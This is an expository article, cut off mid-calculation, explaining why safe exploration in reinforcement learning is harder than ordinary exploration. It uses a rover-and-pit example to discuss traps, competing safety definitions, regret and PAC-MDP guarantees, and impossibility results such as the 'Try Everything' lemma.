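# Why safe exploration in reinforcement learning is harder than ordinary exploration

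## What is exploration, and when is it safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions, without being told the right answers. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the outcome was. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Programs have learned backgammon, Go and robot control this way. The agent usually has to try an action to find out what it does, and trying actions whose effects it does not yet know is called exploration. A bad trial in a video game only loses some points, but a robot, a power grid or a patient may not recover from one. Safe exploration is the problem of collecting the data that learning needs without causing such damage.

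### The model the agent lacks

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a rover crossing unfamiliar ground, the state is the square it is on, the action is the direction it tries to move, and the transition model describes which moves the terrain allows.

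A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or after each history, and the choice may be random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total is often the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

An agent that already knows the whole MDP has no need to explore. It can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, which derives each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, and it can rule out a disastrous action without trying it. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally lacks the transition model. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, explain that the agent usually starts by acting at random, improves as it collects data, and must keep choosing between using what it has learned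 and taking an inferior, possibly unsafe action to learn more. It has to explore sometimes, because an agent that only takes the action that looks best so far may never make the observation that would have changed its estimate.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration methods have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy takes a random action some fixed fraction of the time. R-MAX treats poorly known actions as if they gave the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks them out. An agent using R-MAX would therefore be drawn to a cliff edge it had not yet explored. The paper also warns that more sophisticated exploration methods, which follow a coherent plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions.

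### A rover that can go down but not up

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a small world in which the danger is easy to see. The agent is a rover on a rectangular grid, where each square has a height from 1 to 5. All five heights are equally likely for any square the rover hasn't seen. The rover can try to move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. If that square is more than one level higher than its current one, the move fails and the rover stays where it is. It can therefore descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the exact heights of only the squares that touch it.

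Suppose the rover has been travelling south-east, and every square it has seen has height 3 except the next one in that direction, which has height 1. Moldovan and Abbeel's ordinary explorer, an adaptation of R-MAX, gives each move a bonus proportional to the number of unseen squares it would uncover. Moving south-east would uncover five, and no other single move would uncover more than four, so the rover goes down to the lower square.

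It cannot go back the way it came, because the squares behind it are now two levels up. Its only possible exits are the five squares it has just uncovered, and if all five have height 3 or more, it will stay in the pit for good. If all heights are equally likely, the chance of that is $(3/5)^5$, or about 8 percent. Over ten such descents in separate places, the chance of at least one dead end is above one half, and the bonus will keep rewarding these descents.

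A pit like this is a trap, which is a set of states that the agent can enter but never leave. A trap can be larger than one square. In a second experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on real Martian terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, and the explorer without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater. A trap also does not have to be a place. A crashed helicopter cannot repair itself, so being crashed is a trap too.

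### Three meanings of "safe"

Most people would call the descent into the pit unsafe, but whether it is formally unsafe depends on the definition, and the literature has many. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to write a safety constraint, which is a condition on states, actions or total cost that the agent must respect. It treats the ability to return as a further formulation outside its framework. Three definitions matter most for exploration, and each permits a kind of harm that another would rule out.

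**A constraint at every step.** A function $c(s,a)$ measures the danger of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent must always keep it below a threshold. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island. At each step the robot receives its distance to the nearest water, and it must keep that distance above zero from the first step of learning.

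A learner with noisy measurements cannot be certain of staying safe, so algorithms guarantee safety only with high probability. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) requires that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action over the whole run. A weaker guarantee is that each single step is probably safe. If every step is safe with probability 99.9 percent, independently of the others, a run of a thousand steps has only about a 37 percent chance of being free of accidents.

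A step-by-step check misses the rover's trap because the rover breaks no rule by descending into the pit or by sitting there afterwards. In a variant that *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* calls "delayed danger", an action does no harm itself but leads to a state in which every available action is harmful. A constraint on the whole future would rule out that first action, but a check on the next step alone would not.

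**A limit on expected total cost** allows the agent to incur some cost, provided that the discounted total, averaged over many runs, stays within a budget $d$: $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$. This is one of the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single objective and optimize it with standard methods.

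In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) consider a budget on expected cost appropriate for soft costs such as wear or battery use, but a poor match for catastrophes. Frequent minor damage and rare severe damage can have the same average cost. Suppose one policy scuffs a wheel on every run, at a cost of 1, and another completes 99 runs in 100 without damage but wrecks the rover on the other, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, so a budget of 1 allows both.

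A small enough budget does limit the chance of disaster. If each unsafe step costs one unit and there is no discounting, the probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1 percent. The usual budget in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, is 25, which is too large for the inequality to give any protection. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that limiting a well-chosen expected cost can also limit the probability of collision, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero, which allows no violations because costs are never negative. Even a zero budget doesn't prevent the agent from getting stuck in the pit, unless somebody has assigned a cost to being stuck.

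Safety can be defined as **the continued ability to get back**, meaning that an agent is safe as long as it could still return, with a probability fixed in advance, to a starting point or another place known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel drew this definition from how people learn. A novice flying a model helicopter stays low enough at first that shutting it off would land it safely, and a skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift. The rover's descent does count as unsafe under this definition, because there may be no way back.

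This standard misses harm from which the agent recovers. For example, it counts no harm when a robot arm hits a bystander and then swings back to its rest position. If every movement strains the arm's joints, the standard also counts no harm until a joint breaks.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) show separate failures of safety in the first and third senses. They simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The constraint forbade the rover to attempt slopes that were too steep. An explorer that respected the constraint but did not check for a way back soon reached a square from which no safe path led to its next target. A second explorer, which checked for a way back but ignored the constraint, crossed the rim of the crater and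 eventually attempted a forbidden slope.

The second failure is partly due to how Turchetta and colleagues set up the problem. Their transition model treats the ground as flat, with every square reachable, and only the constraint represents danger, so a check for a way back that uses only the transition model will always find one. Moldovan and Abbeel's grid includes the cliffs in the transition model, so the same check can detect moves that leave no way back. Whether a definition of safety catches a danger therefore depends on whether the modeller put that danger in the transition model or in the constraint.

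Adding traps to the list of forbidden states would fix the first two definitions only if the map were known. Whether a low square belongs to a trap depends on the heights around it, which the rover has not yet seen.

### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

All three definitions can apply either to the agent's final policy or to everything it does while learning. Much work on safe reinforcement learning concerns the final policy. Wagner and colleagues, for example, explicitly put safe exploration outside their scope. They want a final policy that avoids violations, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where accidents do no harm. This is reasonable where such a setting exists, but a guarantee that starts when learning ends doesn't help an agent that has to learn in the place where it works.

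*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) treats lost reward and safety differently for an agent that learns over a series of episodes. It adds up lost reward over all the episodes, so a poor start is acceptable if later episodes make up for it. But the safety budget must hold in each episode separately, including the first, when the agent knows least, so good later episodes can't compensate for wrecking a robot in an early one.

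Some methods guarantee safety only once the policy has converged, and others only on average. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) rejects both guarantees as too weak if a single violation can cause serious harm.

Published test results often don't distinguish safety during training from the safety of the trained policy. A trained policy can score well on safety no matter how many times the agent crashed while learning it. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), common measures either ignore what happened during training or give only a general impression of it. The paper proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, on the view that many violations in a row are more serious than the same number spread out.

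From here on, "safe" means safe during learning, unless the text says otherwise.

### The circle

The agent must know which actions are safe before it can collect the data it needs to learn this. Ordinary exploration avoids this difficulty because a bad trial only loses some reward and still yields a useful observation. For the rover at the edge of the pit, the surest way to find out whether the pit is a trap is to go in, which it ought not to do. Murali and colleagues observe that an agent that starts with no knowledge of safety cannot certify a single state, so nothing would constrain its first action. Turchetta and colleagues call the task hopeless unless the agent begins somewhere safe. They also call it impossible without some prior knowledge of how safety varies, because if safety can change abruptly from one square to the next, measuring one square reveals nothing about its neighbor.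 The agent therefore needs some knowledge from outside its own trials, though it may not need much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge of tigers is enough to tell which purchase is safer.

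## What do standard exploration methods guarantee, and on what assumption?

Ordinary exploration methods avoid this circle because they let the agent try an action before anyone knows whether it is safe. Many of them come with a proof that the agent will eventually act almost as well as if it had known the MDP from the start. The proofs require the agent to try every action that might be best, usually many times. This is harmless if the agent can undo every mistake, which most of the proofs assume. The others do not need that assumption, but only because their measure of success ignores permanent damage.

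### Random actions

An epsilon-greedy agent acts at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise takes the action it estimates will bring the most reward in the long run. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) observe in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that practitioners often choose such methods for their simplicity, although the methods explore some tasks very inefficiently. Their paper gives the first bounds for this kind of exploration on regret and on the amount of data needed. The amount of data depends on what they call the myopic exploration gap, a property of the task and the exploration method, and quadruples when the gap halves.

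*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an older guarantee, which holds in the limit, for agents whose random exploration fades over time. Exploration must fade for the agent to settle on the best policy, but slowly enough that the agent still takes every action infinitely often in every state. One schedule that works sets $\varepsilon$ to $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The agent's estimates then converge to the correct values if the MDP is communicating, meaning the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. Otherwise, it could not keep returning to every state to retry the actions there.

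Suppose that one action in four is always fatal, the action with the highest estimate is never fatal, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The agent then dies at each step with probability $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, so its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.975^{100}$, or about 8 percent.

No schedule for reducing $\varepsilon$ can both keep the agent alive and satisfy the convergence theorem in this example, because the theorem requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, and the fatal action kills it the first time. If the agent acts randomly with probability $1/n$ at step $n$, its chance of being alive is about 8 percent after 10,000 steps and 2.6 percent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the probability is $1/n^2$ instead, the agent has a 64 percent chance of surviving forever, but it takes only 1.6 random actions on average, too few to try all four actions, and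 the theorem no longer applies. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) concludes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Bonuses for unknown actions

In R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent always has a complete model of the MDP, though it is wrong at first. Initially, every action in every state of the model gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps receiving that reward forever. The agent computes the best plan under the model for a fixed number of steps, follows it and records where each action leads. Once it has taken an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies and computes a new plan.

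The agent never has to decide whether to explore or collect reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an optimal plan in the model either earns close to the optimal reward in the real MDP or has a good chance of leading the agent to an action it has little data on. There are only finitely many such actions, so exploration must end. With high probability, the agent reaches near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the planning horizon and the accuracy required.

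With 10 states, a horizon of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the proof requires at least $(4 \times 10 \times 10 / 0.1)^3$, or 64 billion, trials of each action in each state. Experimenters use far fewer, and *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out that the guarantee no longer holds when they do this. But if an action destroys the agent on the first trial, the agent can't complete even two trials of it.

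R-MAX's guarantee still holds in an MDP with traps, because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as the average reward it earns from the worst starting state. Suppose the rover earns 1 per step on open ground and 0 in a pit it cannot leave. The worst starting state is the pit, where every policy earns 0, so R-MAX only has to earn an average of 0, and a rover that falls into the pit on its first move meets that standard.

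Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice with a similar example. If a single wrong action in the first state leads somewhere very bad, a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right one. It has to compare the actions, which requires visiting the state many times. They say their results are mainly of interest when every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that most authors present reachability as a harmless technical assumption, though it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. It does not hold on their simulated Martian terrain, where the explorer without a safety rule got stuck in a crater.

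### Regret, diameter and optimism

A guarantee about eventual performance does not reveal how much the agent loses on the way. Regret measures that loss. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after $T$ steps as

$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\rho^*$ is the average reward per step of the best policy and $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives at step $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent is learning. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the agent goes on losing the same amount per step forever.

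How fast an agent can learn depends on how long it takes to recover from a mistake. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter $D$, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the agent follows the fastest policy for each pair. An MDP with finitely many states is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. Moldovan and Abbeel, among others, call such MDPs "ergodic", but in the standard theory the word means that every policy eventually reaches every state.

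Their algorithm, UCRL2, is a version of UCRL, and its principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works in rounds:

1. From the data so far, the agent estimates each action's reward and transition probabilities, with a margin of error that shrinks as it takes the action more often.
2. It considers every MDP that lies within these margins and selects the one that would allow the highest average reward.
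3. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it starts a new round.

The agent earns the predicted reward if the optimistic MDP is right, and otherwise collects data that will help to rule it out.

The data rule out very little at first. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) uses a similar algorithm with an explicit margin for the transition probabilities. With 10 states, 4 actions and a 5 percent chance of error, an agent at step one million must have taken an action about 570 times in a state before this margin excludes any transition probabilities. Until then, even if an action always leads into a pit, the algorithm cannot rule out that it always leads to the best state.

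Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

Without the constant and the logarithm, this is $D S \sqrt{AT}$, or $20{,}000\,D$ for $S=10$, $A=4$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed about a million, and the bound is uninformative once $D$ exceeds 50. With the constant and the logarithm restored and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.8 million times $D$, which is uninformative even for $D=1$. The full bound becomes informative only over much longer runs. For $D=10$, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step after about 270 billion steps.

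These are worst-case figures, and the agent will usually do better, but no algorithm can remove the dependence on the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any learner there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ (for $S$ and $A$ of at least 10 and large enough $D$ and $T$). They explain that an exploratory action may take the agent into a bad region from which it needs up to $D$ steps to return, so a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound. Later algorithms reduce the upper bound to about $\sqrt{DSAT}$. In the example this is roughly $6{,}300\sqrt{D}$, which stays below a million until $D$ reaches 25,000. A single trap makes $D$ infinite, and then neither bound guarantees anything.

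Low regret also requires the agent to keep returning to regions that look bad. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) prove that a learner whose regret stays small in every MDP of a given class must keep gathering information about inferior regions, visiting them a number of times that grows like the logarithm of $T$. An agent that dismissed a region after one bad experience would sometimes be wrong and would then lose reward at every later step. They describe the communicating assumption as standard, so the theory still mostly concerns worlds in which these visits do no lasting harm.

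An infinite diameter can be harmless. In one of Bartlett and Tewari's examples, the agent can move from a state with a reward of slightly less than 1 per step to one with a reward of exactly 1, and can never go back. The diameter is infinite because the move is irreversible, but the agent loses nothing by making it. An irreversible move does permanent damage only if the agent can get less reward afterward than it could have without moving. An agent that has never made the move cannot tell whether it would do such damage.

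### Posterior sampling

Another way to explore is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The agent gives each possible environment a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It draws one environment at random according to them, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent acts on each draw for one effective horizon, which is the time that contains almost all the weight of the discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1 percent of the weight left out, that is 459 steps.

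Under this method, an agent takes an action only if it is best in some environment that still has positive probability. This makes the agent more selective than random exploration would. Prior knowledge would protect it by ruling out the guesses that lead to dangerous actions. Without such knowledge, it takes risks in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose the rover assigns a 90 percent chance to the pit being a trap and a 10 percent chance to it being an easy way to richer ground. It then has a 10 percent chance of descending at the first draw. If it learns nothing new about the pit, the chance that it has descended after ten draws is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent.

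A Bayes-optimal agent averages over all the environments before it chooses, so it might decide to stay out of the pit for good. But Leike and colleagues note that such agents generally fail to become optimal in the long run, because they may stop exploring too soon. They prove that with posterior sampling, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value it could still obtain tends to zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one. They also prove that the regret of posterior sampling grows more slowly than $T$, but only under the additional assumption of recoverability, which means roughly that a mistake does not permanently lower what the agent can achieve. They call this assumption unavoidable.

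### States the agent can never reach

UCRL can also fail in an MDP that contains no danger, if some of its states are unreachable. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that programmers often define more states than the agent can reach. In a standard taxi simulation, a state combines the position of the taxi, the position of the passenger and the destination. Of the 500 combinations, 100 can't be reached from any permitted start. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but a player who starts with a solid wall will never see it.

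UCRL assigns the maximum reward to every state the agent has not visited, and the highest probability compatible with the data to every transition that leads there. After many failed attempts that probability is tiny but never zero, which is enough because UCRL maximizes the long-run average reward. If the agent will eventually reach a state that gives the maximum reward forever, its average is the maximum, however long it takes to get there. The agent therefore keeps trying new ways to reach an unreachable state, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the taxi experiment of Fruit and colleagues, UCRL's regret clearly grew in this way. When they removed the 100 unreachable states, UCRL learned normally.

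TUCRL fixes this by temporarily ruling out some transitions. If the agent has taken an action in a state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ and the action has never led to an unvisited state, the algorithm treats a transition from that state to an unvisited one under that action as impossible. With 10 states and 4 actions, the limit is 158 trials at step one million and 316 at step four million. Because the limit rises, the algorithm may later reconsider a transition it had excluded. The agent needs to try again because it may have been unlucky, but each renewed attempt adds a jump to its regret. After an initial period of linear growth, TUCRL's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The regret bound includes the diameter of only the part of the MDP in which the agent can move around, so unreachable states no longer make the bound infinite.

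Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge and works for any finite MDP, but they assume that the agent starts in a set of mutually reachable states. In the general version of the theorem, the agent must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps. They consider the assumption common in practice because many test problems put the agent back at the start after each attempt. The assumption fails for a rover that can get stuck in a pit, because nothing puts it back at the start.

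They also prove that an agent cannot stop trying early without taking a different risk. In their example, the agent starts in a state $x$ with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward, but with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$ it moves the agent to a state $y$, where it can get a reward of 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent can never reach $y$ and forgoes a reward of 1/2 each time it tries.

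In communicating MDPs, UCRL's regret eventually grows only as the logarithm of $T$. To match this when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent must make only about $\ln T$ attempts to reach $y$. But if $\varepsilon$ is small and positive, it needs about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to have a good chance of succeeding, which it will not have made until $T$ is about $e^{1/\varepsilon}$. Until then it will probably still be in $x$, losing 1/2 at every step. The diameter here is $1/\varepsilon$, so this period of linear regret lasts about 500 million steps for a diameter of 20 and more than $10^{43}$ for a diameter of 100. Fruit and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret when some states are unreachable must have an exponentially long period of linear regret in some other MDP. They chose to have TUCRL keep trying and accept regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

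Unreachable states and traps both make the diameter infinite. An agent that chases an unreachable state wastes time only until it gives up, whereas an agent in a trap can't end the loss by changing its behaviour. TUCRL's rule doesn't protect against traps, because it excludes a transition only after many failed attempts, and a single successful transition is enough to trap the agent.

### Success measured from inside the trap

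One family of guarantees seems to avoid the problem, because it needs neither a finite diameter nor a way back. Researchers call an algorithm PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if it acts badly on only a limited number of steps. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count a step $t$ as bad if

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon.$$

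Here $s_t$ is the agent's current state, $V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t)$ is its expected discounted reward from there if it continues with its algorithm, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve from there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of bad steps must stay below a polynomial in the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\delta$. R-MAX meets this definition, with a bound of about $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$.

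The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, wherever its earlier actions have taken it. Suppose again that the rover earns 1 per step on open ground and 0 in the pit, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The best value is 100 on open ground and 0 in the pit. Once the rover is in the pit, its own value is also 0, so no later step counts as bad. If it falls in on its first move, only that move counts as bad. If it falls in later, at most 459 steps count as bad, which are the step into the pit and the 458 before it, when the coming fall already reduces the rover's value by more than 1. Over a million steps, however, a rover that fell in at the start has a regret of about a million.

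Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that they place no limit on when the algorithm acts badly or how badly it acts. For the rover, with 10 states and 4 actions, the R-MAX bound allows 400 trillion bad steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and any one of them could be irreversible. They prefer this kind of bound partly because it does not depend on quantities such as the diameter, which may be hard to determine beforehand. A traditional regret bound does count the loss at every step in the pit, but no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every MDP that may contain traps. The PAC-MDP guarantee is attainable in such MDPs because it does not count the continuing loss after a fall.

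Jaksch and colleagues distinguish regret along the path the agent takes from regret along the path the best policy would have taken. In their extreme example, $\gamma$ is zero, so only the next reward counts. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then has no regret along its own path, but it may never visit the states where the best rewards are. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) makes the same point about PAC-MDP bounds. They guarantee good behaviour only in the states the agent visits, so an agent can satisfy one and still need infinitely many steps to find a policy that is good everywhere. The same distinction explains why Leike and colleagues need recoverability for only one of their two results. Their convergence theorem doesn't need it because it compares the agent with the best it can still do after everything that has happened, even if the agent is in a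 trap and can no longer achieve anything.

Regret measured over episodes can also fail to reflect a trap. Kosoy describes two common definitions of regret for agents that learn over a series of episodes. One assumes that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, so no trap is permanent. The other lets the state carry over, but compares the agent in each episode with a policy that copies the agent in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. If the agent fell into a trap in the third episode, the comparison policy for the fourth is in the trap too. The agent's regret can therefore grow more slowly than $T$ even if the agent never escapes. Kosoy considers such guarantees unacceptable for a spacecraft or for surgery, unless the agent can make its fatal mistakes in a sufficiently accurate simulation.

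## Can any learner be sure of doing well when some mistakes are permanent?

When some mistakes are permanent, no learner can be sure of doing well by trial and error alone. This provably holds for every algorithm, even with only two actions to choose from. An agent can avoid this limit by asking a person or a trusted policy what to do, but the guarantees for this approach require strong assumptions, and some guarantees allow the agent to ask at more than half of all steps.

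### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent starts in a state with two actions it has never tried. One leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads permanently to a state that gives 0. The agent can't tell which action is which from anything it observes beforehand.

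Before the first observation, an algorithm can only set the probability $p$ of taking the first action. If that action leads to Heaven, the expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)(T-1)$. If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is $p(T-1)$. The two add up to $T-1$, so at least one of them is $(T-1)/2$ or more. Over a million steps, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of about half a million or more in at least one of the two worlds. The agent finds out which world it is in after one step, when it can no longer use the knowledge. If it could leave both states, it would lose only a step or two of reward from a wrong first choice.

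Kosoy uses a similar pair of environments to show that even if the agent knows the true environment is one of the two, its regret grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of them.

Adding a safe way to do nothing does not solve the problem either. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can, at each step, abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to a policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. In one of their proofs, every situation is far from anything the agent knows. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and a loss about as large as the number of steps in the run in the other. Over a million steps, an agent that never commits forgoes a reward of a million in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses about a million in the second. They get a better result only when enough situations resemble familiar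 ones, and they assume that similar situations bring similar rewards.

### A weaker goal

Since low regret is out of reach, a designer might ask only that the agent eventually does as well as it still can. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave this goal two precise forms. Write $h_{<t}$ for everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$, and $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns from then on in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the most that any policy could earn from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if

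$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every computable environment $\nu$, which means every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero, so that it may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

The class of computable environments is far larger than the class of finite MDPs. A computable environment may have hidden states and rules that change over time, and it may never repeat itself. In one example, the agent earns a reward only by correctly saying whether the current step number is prime.

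Both definitions measure success from the agent's current position, as PAC-MDP guarantees do. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives nothing afterwards is asymptotically optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a goal this lenient leaves very little room for caution. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but there is no point after which nearly every reward is nearly maximal. Without this assumption, an agent might already be getting almost all the available reward, and would lose nothing if it stopped exploring.

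From this they derive what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Take any computable policy, any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps $m$. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that policy for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely many times. The proof is easiest to follow for a single action $b$:

1. Suppose that the agent takes $b$ in the recurring situation only $n-1$ times and then never again.
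2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes $b$ there for the $n$th time. From then on, every reward is 1. This environment is computable because the true one is.
3. Since the agent never makes the $n$th attempt, it observes the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, taking $b$ would be worth 1 every time the situation recurs. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because the true environment has no heaven. The gap therefore never shrinks to zero, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, as the definition requires.

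A rover that repeatedly passes the same pit without going down cannot rule out a world in which the first descent brings maximal reward forever, because nothing it sees from the rim is evidence against that world. A rover that must succeed in every computable environment therefore has to descend eventually.

Suppose that the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, and that at each one the same course of action would destroy it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows this course over and over, so its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, that chance is below 0.005 percent after 10,000 attempts. The agent can therefore survive only if the opportunities stop recurring.

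Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated. They argue that a person or an autopilot that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its normal capacity. The word doesn't suit every agent, since a chess program has never been able to destroy itself and isn't impaired by that. They also accept that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. The theorem doesn't depend on the word. It states that any event the agent's full history would reveal, including many kinds of harm to others, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

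The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it holds only if the opportunities make up a lasting share of all steps. Such an agent may survive dangers that come up more and more rarely.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof works only if the imaginary environment belongs to the class in which the agent must succeed. If the rover's designers know that no pit contains everlasting reward and build that knowledge into the rover, the proof no longer implies that it must go down into one. Cohen and colleagues limit their claim to agents that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". They chose such a broad class because the real world is not a small, fully observable MDP, and they wanted to know whether the difficulty might disappear as agents become more advanced.

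No computer program meets the theorem's conditions exactly, because, as Lattimore and Hutter had already proved, no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even if the environments are deterministic. The theorem also does not specify when the destruction will happen. For both reasons, it cannot be used to predict what will happen to a particular robot. It does show that a designer cannot have both eventual optimality in every conceivable world and lasting survival in a dangerous one.

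R-MAX's initial model also assumes that every untried action leads to this kind of paradise. R-MAX drops this assumption about an action after trying it enough times, but an agent that must succeed in every computable environment can never drop it.

### A cautious agent can stop too early

The theorem does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, and a Bayes-optimal agent may stop without any special rule. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives either 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on, or always 0. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to "always 0", 1/4 to $i=0$, and decreasing probabilities to later steps. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

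If the agent never tries action 1, it can expect 0.5. If it tries the action at step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that it will earn 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. The value of trying is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

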